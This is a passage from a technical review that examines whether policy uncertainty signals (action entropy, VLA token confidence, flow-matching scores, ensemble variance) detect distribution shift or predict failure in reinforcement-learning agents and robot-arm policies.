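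Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* with an agent that could ask for help. They trained one PPO agent with the coin at the right-hand end of each level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

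Trinh and colleagues tried five triggers based on the agent's action distribution. With one, the agent asked an expert for help when its entropy was too high. With the other four, it asked when the probability or logit of either its most likely action or the action it had sampled was too low. They set the thresholds at percentiles of the values recorded in training. They then compared the triggers at equal rates of asking, since any agent can do well if the expert plays most of the game.

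The agent did better with each of the five triggers than with no help, even when it rarely asked, and the triggers did not differ significantly. But it mostly asked once it had reached the far wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training did not sharpen the agent's action distribution there, because the episode ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it never had to act at the wall without a coin. If so, high entropy does mark an unfamiliar state, as Sedlmeier and colleagues proposed, but the agent reaches an unfamiliar state only after its mistake.

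By construction, a threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask the expert on 20% of steps in training. With the coin moved, the agent again asked on very nearly 20% of steps, and the rates matched at the other percentiles too. A detector that triggers equally often before and after a change, at every threshold, has an AUROC of 0.5. The comparison is imperfect because the expert's actions affected which states came next, but it suggests that moving the coin hardly altered the overall distribution of entropy, even though it changed where in the level the high values occurred.

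Asking for help at random did significantly better than any of the five triggers. If the coin is within reach for ten steps, an agent that asks on a random 20% of steps has an 89% chance of getting at least one expert action during those steps. An agent that asks only at the wall gets none during them, although the expert can still start to lead it back. Trinh and colleagues similarly suspect that random asking works because it brings in the expert early.

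They then used Deep SVDD to look for unusual observations instead of uncertain actions. This detector learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. On raw images, it barely beat the action-based triggers, which isn't surprising because the coin covers very few pixels. On features from the policy's second-to-last layer, it did about as well as asking at random, but its requests had no detectable connection with the coin.

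Trinh and colleagues trained two more askers with PPO on the moved-coin levels themselves, with the expert present, to find out how much better an asker could be. One received the image, and the other received the original policy's features. Both did far better than every other method, so the other methods had plenty of room for improvement, but the two differed sharply in when they asked.

| Input to the trained asker | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
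|---|---|---|
| Image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Policy's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The image-based asker had learned to ask about the coin, while the feature-based one asked near ledges, where many of the coins in its training levels lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the policy's features don't represent the coin, because the policy could earn full reward in its own training by running right. Action entropy is computed from those features, so it couldn't respond to the coin either.

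That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. The features may have contained information about the coin that the feature-based asker ignored because asking at ledges already worked well. Trinh and colleagues could have checked this by training a small classifier to predict the coin's presence from the features. Langosco and colleagues also found that agents trained with the coin always at the end missed a moved coin less often than a policy that could not see the coin would have, so the coin must have influenced the actions of those agents, at least. A safer conclusion is that the features represent the coin too weakly to be useful as a warning.

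Predicted returns would have been no better at revealing the change in that case. PPO trains a second output, the critic, to estimate future reward, and Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more often.

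### Asking for help in 19 environments

CoinRun with a moved coin is a single case, built to expose a particular failure. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench, a rule decides at each step whether a novice policy or an expert controls the body they share. The designer has to choose this rule without access to the expert or the test environment. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 2,600 such rules.

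The changes are mostly increases in difficulty. Three environments are grid worlds that become larger, such as DoorKey, where the agent must find a key to open a door. Eleven are Procgen games that go from easy to hard levels. One of these is CoinRun, where the levels get harder but the coin doesn't move. The last five are robot-arm tasks from the CLIPort suite, with shapes and colours that the novice hasn't seen. Most of these changes count as changes in starting state, although Danesh and colleagues also describe the hard games as having more random elements, which would change the dynamics.

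Each request for help deducts α·R̄ from the agent's reward, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. For example, if the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. At α = 0.5, the agent loses 0.1 points per request, so an agent that leaves the whole episode to the expert keeps 5 of the 10 points. Danesh and colleagues repeat this for several values of α and use the area under the resulting curve as the score.

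They tested five triggers based on the novice's logits. Entropy, the highest probability and the margin between the top two probabilities depend only on the action distribution. The highest logit and the "energy", which is based on ln Σ exp(z), also depend on the absolute size of the logits. Logits of 10 and 0 give the same action probabilities as logits of 20 and 10, and so the same entropy, but the highest logit doubles. The highest logit and the energy can therefore reflect changes in the network that don't affect the action distribution.

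Choosing a threshold is difficult because the test conditions are unknown. Danesh and colleagues simulate them in the training environment by training a deliberately weak novice and having the ordinary novice act as the expert, then choose the threshold that works best. They dropped environments in which the weak novice was a poor stand-in for the ordinary novice, so the 19 that remain may suit threshold methods better than an arbitrary task would.

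No method scored highest in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the simulation, was among the strong performers and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In five, the best method was a fixed rule such as always asking, never asking or tossing a fair coin at every step. The logit-based triggers as a group significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten. Entropy performed much like the other logit-based triggers, and Trinh and colleagues found the same among their five triggers.

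Danesh and colleagues also trained an oracle, a rule for when to ask the expert, using PPO with access to the expert and the test environment. The simple triggers came close to the oracle in three environments. In DoorKey, asking when the highest logit was low matched it. In LavaGap, a grid world where stepping into lava is fatal, the margin and a version of Deep SVDD came closest. In Climber, a vertical platform game, the logit-based triggers were statistically indistinguishable from the oracle.

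In the robot-arm tasks, no simple method scored as high as even the weakest version of the oracle. The gap was smallest on a task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, where the weakest oracle scored 0.83 and the best logit-based trigger scored 0.73. On the other four, the oracles were ahead by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

The weakest oracle on the packing task received only the novice's action probabilities, the same numbers from which a trigger computes the entropy. The action distribution therefore contained useful information about when to ask that was lost when a threshold was applied to a single summary number. For example, the novice might need help when it is uncertain between two particular movements but not when it is equally uncertain between two others. The oracle could learn such differences because it trained in the changed environment with the expert present,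 so a designer who has neither can't use this method.

When Danesh and colleagues chose the thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions, results improved little in most environments, though the games CoinRun and BossFight were exceptions. Replacing the simple rules with the oracle's neural networks brought a large improvement in ten of the 19 environments, so badly chosen thresholds are usually not the main problem. The oracle also did better in 15 environments when its inputs included the raw observation than when it had only the novice's features or probabilities. This fits the CoinRun result, in which the image contained information that was of little use once encoded in the policy's features.

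### What entropy responds to

These results are not directly comparable because "out of distribution" covers too many things. Haider et al. complain that the term has no agreed meaning in reinforcement learning. Sedlmeier and colleagues score an alarm by whether the level is new, Trinh and colleagues by whether the agent gets the coin, and Danesh and colleagues by the reward left after deducting a penalty for help. Entropy can therefore do better than chance at detecting new levels and worse than chance on the other two tests without contradiction.

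Most of the differences can be explained by tracing how a change in the environment reaches the action distribution. The change must first affect the policy's input. Higher gravity in cart-pole does so only through the states the agent goes on to visit. The change must then affect the network's features. New CoinRun levels do this to some extent, because their background, ground and obstacles look different. Moving the coin changes the image but has little effect on the features.

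Even a change that affects the features raises entropy only if it makes the logits more equal. Training sharpens the action distribution, and this sharpness can carry over to similar states, but less so to a position where the agent never had to act, such as the far wall without a coin. This would explain why entropy rises there and not at the coin. It also suggests that PEOC's modest success depends on training with four levels. A policy trained on thousands of levels might also have a sharp action distribution on new ones, and its confidence would often be justified.

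All of these alarms are triggered by high entropy, so they would go off less often after a shift that lowers a policy's average entropy while making control worse. Monitoring for changes in both directions would fix this but cause more false alarms, and it wouldn't help with a Gaussian policy whose spread is fixed.

An agent that asks for help also has to judge whether help would be useful, since a state can be unfamiliar without help being worth anything there. One expert action near the coin can decide the episode, but at the far wall, where the state is unfamiliar and the agent's entropy is high, the expert has to take it all the way back. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) considers the value of help for robots that explore an area with a human operator on call. Its rule for asking uses a learned estimate of the long-run return from requesting help. One of its baselines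 is an alert that goes off when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. Another asks for help when the robot's predicted progress on its own is low and the predicted result of an intervention is high. Neither baseline uses the entropy of the robot's actions.

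## Whether a robot policy's confidence predicts success

Researchers have directly tested whether the action probabilities of robot-arm policies predict success, mostly using vision-language-action models. These models learn mainly by imitation, so their probabilities estimate what a demonstrator would do next. Only experiments can show whether they also predict how likely the robot is to finish the task.

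### From action tokens to one confidence

OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, sets seven quantities at each step: three for the movement of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each quantity into 256 bins and treats every bin as a token, much as a language model treats a word. A softmax gives each bin a probability, and the robot executes the most probable bin in each dimension. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven chosen bins:

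c = (1/7) Σ_d max_k p_d(k)

where p_d(k) is the probability of bin k in dimension d. If six dimensions have a top probability of 0.95 and the gripper has 0.35, the average is 0.86, so near-indecision about the gripper hardly lowers it. The minimum would be 0.35. Zollo and Zemel compared several such rules, and the best one depended on the model. The arithmetic mean had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on average, but the minimum did better for one model and the maximum for another.

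The width of the bins also affects the result. If demonstrators reached for a cup along slightly different paths, a policy that imitates them well spreads its probability over several neighbouring bins, any of which would work. The top bin's probability is then low even though the robot is likely to succeed.

Other token-based models don't always use one token per dimension. MolmoAct uses several tokens per dimension. UniVLA picks four tokens from a codebook of 16, and a decoder turns them jointly into a movement. NORA encodes a chunk (a short sequence of future movements) as one string of tokens. In each case, Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

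### Confidence before the first movement

Zollo and Zemel tested these four models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. They used four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks. Each task had 50 starting arrangements, so each model faced 500 trials per suite. They also tested versions of OpenVLA with weights rounded to 8 and 4 bits on three suites each, for a total of 22 combinations of model and suite. They took each model's confidence from the first step, before the robot had moved.

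The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a forecaster that reports the suite's overall success rate for every trial. If that rate is p, the score is p(1 − p).

| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
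| MolmoAct, LIBERO-10 | 77.2% | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the suites where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no such clear pattern. UniVLA completed 97.2% of the Spatial trials, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of its 0.162 calibration error, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Zollo and Zemel suggest that OpenVLA and MolmoAct do better because their training scores the tokens for each movement directly, whereas the other two models compress movements into codes whose probabilities are less closely related to success.

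Zollo and Zemel conclude that these models can already provide informative confidence signals. I am more doubtful, because the constant forecast has a better Brier score than the model's confidence in all 22 combinations. The constant forecast has the advantage of using the true success rate, so the model's confidence might still be informative after rescaling. But when they replaced each trial's confidence with the suite's average, the Brier scores generally changed little, which suggests that the differences in confidence between trials carried little information.

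The test conditions were also favourable. All the trials took place in simulation, with models fine-tuned on the same suites, and Zollo and Zemel did not deliberately change anything between training and testing. They say their results don't show how the confidence behaves on real robots or under distribution shift.

### Confidence during the task

Zollo and Zemel also tracked confidence through the episode for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between trials that would succeed and trials that would fail tended to be widest around halfway. UniVLA's calibration also improved at first and then got worse. The late decline fits their explanation that a policy can still give its next movement a high probability after an irreversible mistake.

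A live monitor couldn't use the halfway point, because an episode's length is unknown until it ends. In LIBERO, a successful episode ends when the robot completes the task, while a failed one runs until the time limit. The halfway point therefore usually comes later in failed episodes, so some of the gap in confidence may come from comparing different time steps.

Averaging a policy's uncertainty over an episode can hide a brief rise that warns of failure. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the averaging trap in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*. When they averaged the entropy of OpenVLA's tokens over whole episodes, it separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.845 on the Spatial suite but 0.468 on LIBERO-10, slightly worse than chance. They then averaged entropy within a sliding window and scored each episode by its highest window average. The full version of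 the score also weights steps by whether the commanded movement changes direction, and action dimensions by how well they help to predict failure in calibration episodes. The dimension weights favour the gripper and, on several suites, vertical movement. The full score raised the AUROC on LIBERO-10 to 0.838, or to 0.715 when its settings were fitted only on Spatial.

Episode length may account for some of the improvement. Failed episodes last longer and so contain more windows, which would tend to raise their maximum even if entropy were unrelated to failure. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues found that an episode's single highest entropy worked less well than its average. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues made a fairer comparison on LIBERO-10 by cutting off every episode of a task at the same step. They found AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56 for five simple summaries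 of OpenVLA's probabilities or entropy, but did not test the sliding window.

### Policies that repeat trained motions

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test trials use the same tasks as the training demonstrations, with changes in object position too small to see. It introduces a harder version of the benchmark, on which models that had succeeded in over 90% of standard trials had success rates as low as zero.

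The failures looked like replays of training. When the experimenters swapped a bottle of salad dressing for alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup, though its instruction was to pick up the dressing. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. The robot still picked up the dressing when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". When they moved the object, the arm reached for its old position. OpenVLA and π0, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, stopped succeeding once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units. π0's successor, π0.5, kept succeeding until about 0.4.

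Moving or removing an object changes the starting state, and a nonsense instruction removes the cue that marks the goal. In both cases the arm still moves as commanded, so these failures are more like the CoinRun agent running past the coin than the cart-pole controller failing at high gravity.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on memorised trajectories and that the instruction contributes little to their decisions. The claim about the instruction is too strong, because they also found that the policies are severely sensitive to small changes in wording. Zollo and Zemel similarly found that rephrasing the instruction usually changed OpenVLA's first movement, but only slightly. On the Spatial suite, all six motion values stayed the same in only 13% of cases. The instruction therefore affects what the policy does without reliably directing it to the right object.

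*LIBERO-PRO* reports movements and success rates but not confidence. A robot that takes the most probable action will repeat a trained motion whether that action has a probability of 0.99 or 0.30, so these failures alone don't show that the policies were confident.

### Uncertainty in flow-based policies

π0 and π0.5 have no bins and therefore no token probabilities. They use flow matching, which starts from random noise and gradually transforms it into a chunk of movements. Flow time τ runs from 0 to 1, and the training data for the intermediate stages are mixtures:

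x_τ = (1 − τ) · noise + τ · action

A network learns a velocity field v, which gives the direction to move x_τ next, given the camera images and instruction. Different starting noise can lead to different actions.

Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty from the shape of this field. Their score for a chunk of n numbers is

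U(τ) = ((1 − τ)²/τ) · (n + (1 − τ) · div v)

where div v, the divergence, is negative when neighbouring paths converge. If all paths lead to the same action, div v equals −n/(1 − τ) and the score is zero. If neighbouring paths neither converge nor spread apart, div v is zero, and at τ = 0.5 the score is 0.5 for each number in the chunk. The score estimates how much the final action could still vary given the current point on the path.

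To test the score under a shift, they ran π0.5 on LIBERO's Object tasks with objects displaced by increasing amounts.

| Displacement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 54.7% |
| 0.3 | 34.0% |
| 0.4 | 10.2% |

Average uncertainty rose with each increase in displacement at every flow time tested, so some internal signals do respond to a harmful change. The rise was largest at τ = 0.5, the earliest time, when the partly formed action still contains a lot of noise and the field depends more on the images and instruction.

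The flow score can respond to the displacement because the displacement is visible in the camera image, unlike the change in gravity in cart-pole. Ordinary action entropy may well respond too, since at τ = 0.9 the flow score had an average correlation of 0.88 with the entropy of repeatedly sampled action chunks. The two differ mainly when there are several good strategies. When the task was to put two moka pots on a stove, sampled entropy rose a lot because the robot could start with either pot. The flow score changed only modestly because it describes the area around one chosen path.

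This is still limited evidence that the score works as a confidence estimate. The results are averages for each level of displacement, so they don't show how well the score predicts which trials will fail. Ben-Ami and colleagues also don't convert the score into a probability of success. When they used it to decide how soon the robot should look again and replan, success under displacement rose from 47.2% to only 49.2% overall, and from 10.2% to 11.7% at the largest displacement. Replanning earlier probably doesn't help much if the new plan also reaches for the wrong place.

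Other work on flow-based policies tries to isolate epistemic uncertainty. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) compares the velocity fields of π0.5 and a toy model under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The fields have a nearly linear shape when the next action is clear, and depart from it when the models extrapolate beyond their training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures how much two policies' velocities differ along a path generated by one of them. According to *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), this disagreement correlated with success on LIBERO more strongly than six other scores did, including some based on entropy.

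### Averaging and rescaling

The simplest fixes change the reported confidence without changing the robot's actions. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 rephrasings of each instruction, computed OpenVLA's confidence for each and averaged the results. The robot still acted on the original instruction. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite and from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object, about 40% in both cases. On Goal it fell by 24%. The improvements were smaller for NORA and UniVLA, and MolmoAct's ECE rose slightly.

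Brier scores improved much less. On Spatial, for example, the score went from 0.150 to 0.145. Zollo and Zemel report this method for 12 combinations, and only three had a better Brier score than the constant forecast, by 0.001 at most. The averaging therefore mostly brings overall confidence closer to the success rate and does little to distinguish successful trials from failed ones. It also varies the wording but not the image. If an object has moved and the policy reaches for its old position under every wording, all 20 confidences could be high.

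Platt scaling uses recorded successes and failures. It fits two numbers, α and β, in

g(c) = 1/(1 + exp(−(αc + β)))

so that g(c) matches the outcomes as well as possible. If α is positive, a higher original confidence always gives a higher corrected one, so the order of the trials and the AUROC stay the same. The correction can turn a stated 0.95 into 0.60, but it can't make a failed trial rank below a successful one that had a lower confidence.

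Zollo and Zemel fit a separate calibration curve for each of the robot's action dimensions and then average the results. They found that expected calibration error (ECE) could differ by a factor of two between dimensions. Separate curves reduced ECE by up to almost 20% compared with a single curve, using 100 trials for fitting and 400 for testing in each repeat. Separate curves can also change how trials rank by confidence. Suppose one trial has probabilities of 0.9 for sideways movement and 0.5 for the gripper, and another has 0.6 and 0.7. The first has the higher average, but if only the gripper's probability predicts success, the curve for sideways movement will be nearly flat and the second trial will get the higher confidence.

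Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of individual actions, but it can change what a robot does if the robot compares groups of actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies* fits the temperature to expert actions and then picks the action whose neighbourhood has the highest total probability. Suppose one isolated grasp point has a probability of 0.55 and three adjacent points have 0.15 each. The isolated point is more probable than the group, at 0.55 to 0.45. At a temperature of 2, the group is more probable, at 0.61 to 0.39, although the isolated point is still the most probable single action.

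The test covered three manipulation policies, with the temperature fitted on 25 demonstrations per task for PerAct and RVT and on 100 for CLIPort. The first two rows show success rates and the third shows mean reward out of 100.

| Policy | Most probable action | Best neighbourhood | Best neighbourhood after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | 38.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |
| RVT | 60.2 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
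| CLIPort | 80.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Another test added small distractor objects to two of CLIPort's tasks, which changed the starting state. On block stacking, the original rule's mean reward fell from 94.8 to 79.6, while the neighbourhood rule's fell only from 98.2 to 97.1. On assembling kits, the original rule's fell from 57.1 to 48.3 and the neighbourhood rule's from 61.3 to 55.4. Temperature scaling made no difference to CLIPort's overall reward, so the neighbourhood rule is probably more robust because it ignores isolated peaks, rather than because of better calibration.

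### Confidence trained on outcomes

If the original confidence hardly separates successes from failures, rescaling it won't help much. Godwin instead retrains OpenVLA so that its action probabilities depend on outcomes. The method, CalVLA, pairs a moment from a successful trial with a moment from a failed trial of the same task, at nearly the same fraction of the way through the episode. Its loss is

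(max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻))²

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the average token probabilities in the successful and failed trials. If these are 0.85 and 0.80, the loss is 0.0225, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.2. Training changes only a small set of added weights.

On 100 held-out LIBERO-10 trials, the AUROC of the least confident dimension's probability rose from 0.4485 to 0.7327, and the AUROC of the average probability across all seven dimensions reached 0.7392. Godwin scored the trials still running at steps 130 and 260, so successful and failed trials were compared at the same step. But the robot's success rate fell from 58% to 55%, because changing the probabilities can also change which action is most probable. With 100 trials and three training runs, that drop is uncertain.

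A simpler alternative trains a linear predictor on the policy's internal features. It leaves the policy unchanged, so it can't make the robot worse at its task. Its AUROC in the same test was 0.6436, which is 0.096 lower than CalVLA's, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so it is unclear which is better. CalVLA's loss rewards only a gap in confidence between successes and failures, so a confidence of 0.8 needn't mean an 80% chance of success. Godwin did not test CalVLA's calibration or its performance under distribution shift.

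Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a separate predictor on the whole sequence of action probabilities. Ordinary training would compare the prediction at every step with the final outcome, 1 or 0. Their temporal-difference method compares each prediction with the next one, and only the last with the outcome:

loss = Σ_{t<T} (f_t − f_{t+1})² + (f_T − y)²

Here f_t is the predicted probability of success at step t, T is the last step and y is the outcome. If the prediction is 0.9 before a missed grasp and 0.3 after it, training moves the 0.9 towards 0.3. The predictor can therefore learn which moments change the robot's chance of success.

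The predictor was tested on tasks left out of its training. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, temporal-difference training gave an AUROC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.197. Ordinary training did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.72 and a Brier score of 0.206, so most of the gain over the simple summaries came from learning from outcomes. Temporal-difference training made a larger difference on a real WidowX robot arm, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.344 to 0.192. On a real Franka arm, the AUROC was 0.57 and the Brier score was 0.228, only slightly better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast for trials that fail half the time. A predictor that used the Franka policy's internal features had an AUROC of 0.68.

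These results show that the action probabilities can contain information about failure that a simple average loses. They also suggest that a predictor can partly carry over to new tasks, though it still learns from past trials how the probabilities relate to success.

### Old calibration data after a shift

A correction fitted before a shift remains valid only if trials with a given score still succeed at the same rate. Suppose trials with a score of 0.9 succeed 90% of the time and trials with a score of 0.6 succeed 50% of the time, so the fitted map turns 0.6 into 0.5. If 80% of trials have the higher score, the overall success rate is 82%. If hard trials then become more common and only 30% have the higher score, the success rate falls to 62%. The map's average output also falls to 62%, and the map remains calibrated because the success rate at each score hasn't changed.

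Now suppose a change in the environment halves the success rate at each score but leaves the scores unchanged. The map still predicts 82% success on average, while the robot succeeds 41% of the time. Higher gravity in cart-pole has this kind of effect on a memoryless policy. The same problem affects Platt scaling, temperature scaling and predictors trained on outcomes, unless their inputs contain evidence of the change.

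Refitting a confidence score on outcomes from the new environment can restore its calibration but may not make it useful. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) took a confidence score from a prompt ensemble and fitted a new Platt curve for each shifted version of LIBERO before testing it. They did not test a curve fitted before the shift. The table shows their results for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on the *LIBERO-PRO* changes, again with the Brier score of a constant forecast for comparison.

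| Change | Success rate | ECE after refitting | Brier after refitting | Brier of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects' appearance | 65.9% | 0.003 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Objects' positions | 56.8% | 0.060 | 0.233 | 0.245 |
| Wording of the instruction | 77.3% | 0.036 | 0.179 | 0.176 |
| Task | 2.2% | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

When the objects' appearance changed, calibration was almost perfect, but the score was no better than giving every trial the same probability. The prompt ensemble helped slightly, and only when the objects had moved. An operator could learn from the refitted confidence that the robot now fails a third of the time, but would have little idea which trials to stop.

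Huang and colleagues' own method, VLAConf, scores how rarely the policy's internal features occurred in successful demonstrations. They attach random coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, to every demonstration step and train a network to predict them. When many similar steps have different flips, the best prediction is close to zero, so a large prediction indicates an unfamiliar state. Under the same shifts, VLAConf did far better during the episode than the prompt ensemble, with an average Brier score of 0.045 against 0.165.

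That comparison probably makes VLAConf look better than it is. Huang and colleagues measured it halfway through each episode, which again comes later in failed trials, and the method takes the step number as an input. A late step may look unfamiliar simply because successful demonstrations had usually ended by then. On the standard suites, removing the step number raised the Brier score for OpenVLA-OFT from 0.107 to 0.166, about the same as the prompt ensemble's 0.165. Huang and colleagues argue that the step number helps because it indicates which stage of the task to expect, but the data fit both explanations. Before the first movement, when timing can't help, VLAConf scored 0.226 under changes in the objects' appearance, barely better than a constant forecast's 0.228.

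VLAConf was also tested in 151 trials on a real robot arm. Its Brier score was 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. A constant forecast of each task's success rate would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.25, so VLAConf did not beat it on any task.

Conformal prediction uses past episodes to set an alarm threshold, and is sometimes presented as a way to get guarantees from an imperfect score. In a simple version, an engineer records the highest failure score in each of 99 successful episodes and sets the threshold at the 90th smallest. A new successful episode then has at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold throughout. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues vary the threshold over time and stop the robot when its predicted probability of failure exceeds it.

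The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the old and new successful episodes does not depend on their order. A shift can break this condition. If the robot needs longer, unfamiliar movements to succeed in the new environment, the monitor may stop far more than 10% of the trials that would have succeeded. Even without a shift, the guarantee limits only false alarms. A constant score would never exceed its own threshold, so it would satisfy the guarantee and miss every failure.

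## Signals of change outside the action distribution

A warning score can respond to a change in the environment only if the change affects the score's inputs. Action entropy depends on the current observation alone. Many proposed replacements add only the chosen action as an input. Others also use the next observation, which contains evidence of what the action did.

### Uncertainty about returns

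Charpentier and colleagues list four properties that good uncertainty estimates should have. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains, and it should be higher in environments very different from those the agent trained in. An agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty, as in Thompson sampling, should also learn from less experience and generalise better than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.

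They added four methods of estimating uncertainty to DQN, which normally gives a single predicted return per action. Dropout switches off a random 20% of the network's units, repeats this 80 times and measures how much the predictions vary. The ensemble consists of 80 separately trained networks. Deep kernel learning compares a state's internal features with a set of learned reference points, and its uncertainty is highest when the features are far from all of them. The evidential network estimates how densely the training data covered the features around a state and treats the result as an amount of evidence n. It then mixes its own estimate χ with a deliberately vague prior:

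χ_post = (n_prior · χ_prior + n · χ) / (n_prior + n)

With n_prior = 1, the network contributes 99% of the estimate for a familiar state with n = 99, while the prior contributes 99% for an unfamiliar state with n = 0.01.

Charpentier and colleagues first replaced the states of cart-pole, Acrobot and LunarLander (a simulated spacecraft landing) with pure noise. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network detected the noise very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Only the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training.

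The graded disturbances are a more informative test than pure noise, which is easy to detect. Charpentier and colleagues multiplied the observed state by random factors, varied physical parameters such as gravity and pole length, or disturbed the actions. They disturbed the actions by varying the force of the push in cart-pole and by replacing some actions with random ones in the other two tasks. This changes the dynamics, as varying gravity does.

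Stronger disturbances to the states and actions lowered every method's return. The uncertainty estimates from deep kernel learning and the evidential network rose consistently with larger state disturbances and with most of the other disturbances. Disturbed actions were the hardest to detect. When the physics varied, all four methods still had high returns if they sampled from epistemic uncertainty, so there was little failure to detect.

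Theory predicts much of this pattern. Charpentier and colleagues prove that, as a state is scaled towards infinity, the deep kernel model's uncertainty returns to its prior level and the evidential network's evidence falls to zero. Multiplying the observations by random factors can produce such extreme states. Changing the force of a push affects only what happens after the current state, so the theorems give no guarantee in that case.

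### When the models agree and are all wrong

In the earlier cart example, the motor strength changes from 1 to 2.5. Five dynamics models trained before the change predict that a push of size 1 will move the cart 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, with a variance of 0.0002. After the change, they make the same predictions for the same push from the same position, so the variance is also the same. But the cart now moves 2.5, so the average prediction is wrong by 1.5, over 100 times the predictions' standard deviation.

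If the models in an ensemble are frozen and take only the state and action as input, the variance across their predictions is a fixed function of the state and action. New dynamics therefore can't change the variance at a given state and action. The same is true of uncertainty estimates from frozen critics, dropout, deep kernels and evidential networks with these inputs. Adding more networks to the ensemble doesn't help, because none of them has been trained on data from the new dynamics.

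The models in a frozen ensemble can still disagree once the new dynamics take the system somewhere unfamiliar. With the stronger motor, the cart that started at a distance of 1 from its target is more than 9 away after ten steps. The models may well disagree there, but the controller has already failed by then. With a much weaker motor, b = 0.1, they might never disagree, because every position the cart passes through is familiar. The policy's action of −0.9x now shrinks the distance by only 9% per step, so the cart needs 25 steps to get as close to the target as it used to get in one.

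| Signal from a frozen model | Inputs | Can it respond to new dynamics at a familiar state and action? |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | Current observation | No |
| Disagreement, dropout, deep kernel or evidential uncertainty | Current state and action | No |
| Novelty of one observation | Current observation | No |
| Prediction error | Current state, action and next state | Yes |
| Patterns in a window of observations | Several successive observations | Yes, if the change alters the pattern |

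Detecting a pure dynamics shift therefore requires comparing predictions with what happened or updating the models on new data. In Li's RSCA experiments, disagreement rose after gravity changed, but the models were still learning from recent transitions, so the result doesn't show that disagreement would have risen in a frozen ensemble.

### The claim that critic variance detects any shift

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*. Their method, UARL, uses the variance among several critics, networks that each predict the return Q(s,a). They argue that any nonzero shift in the dynamics changes the correct returns by at least an amount proportional to the shift, and that "our ensemble variance will reliably detect" this change.

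Let φ be a physical parameter such as mass or gravity, and let Q_φ be the correct returns when the parameter has that value. Danesh and colleagues assume that the reward changes by at most L_R per unit of change in state and action, and that the distribution of next states shifts by at most L_T per unit of change in φ. They then claim that

max |Q_φₜ − Q_φ| ≥ [γ(L_R + L_T · K) / (1 + γ)] · |φₜ − φ|

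where φₜ is the new value of the parameter, γ is the discount factor and K is the steepest slope of Q_φₜ.

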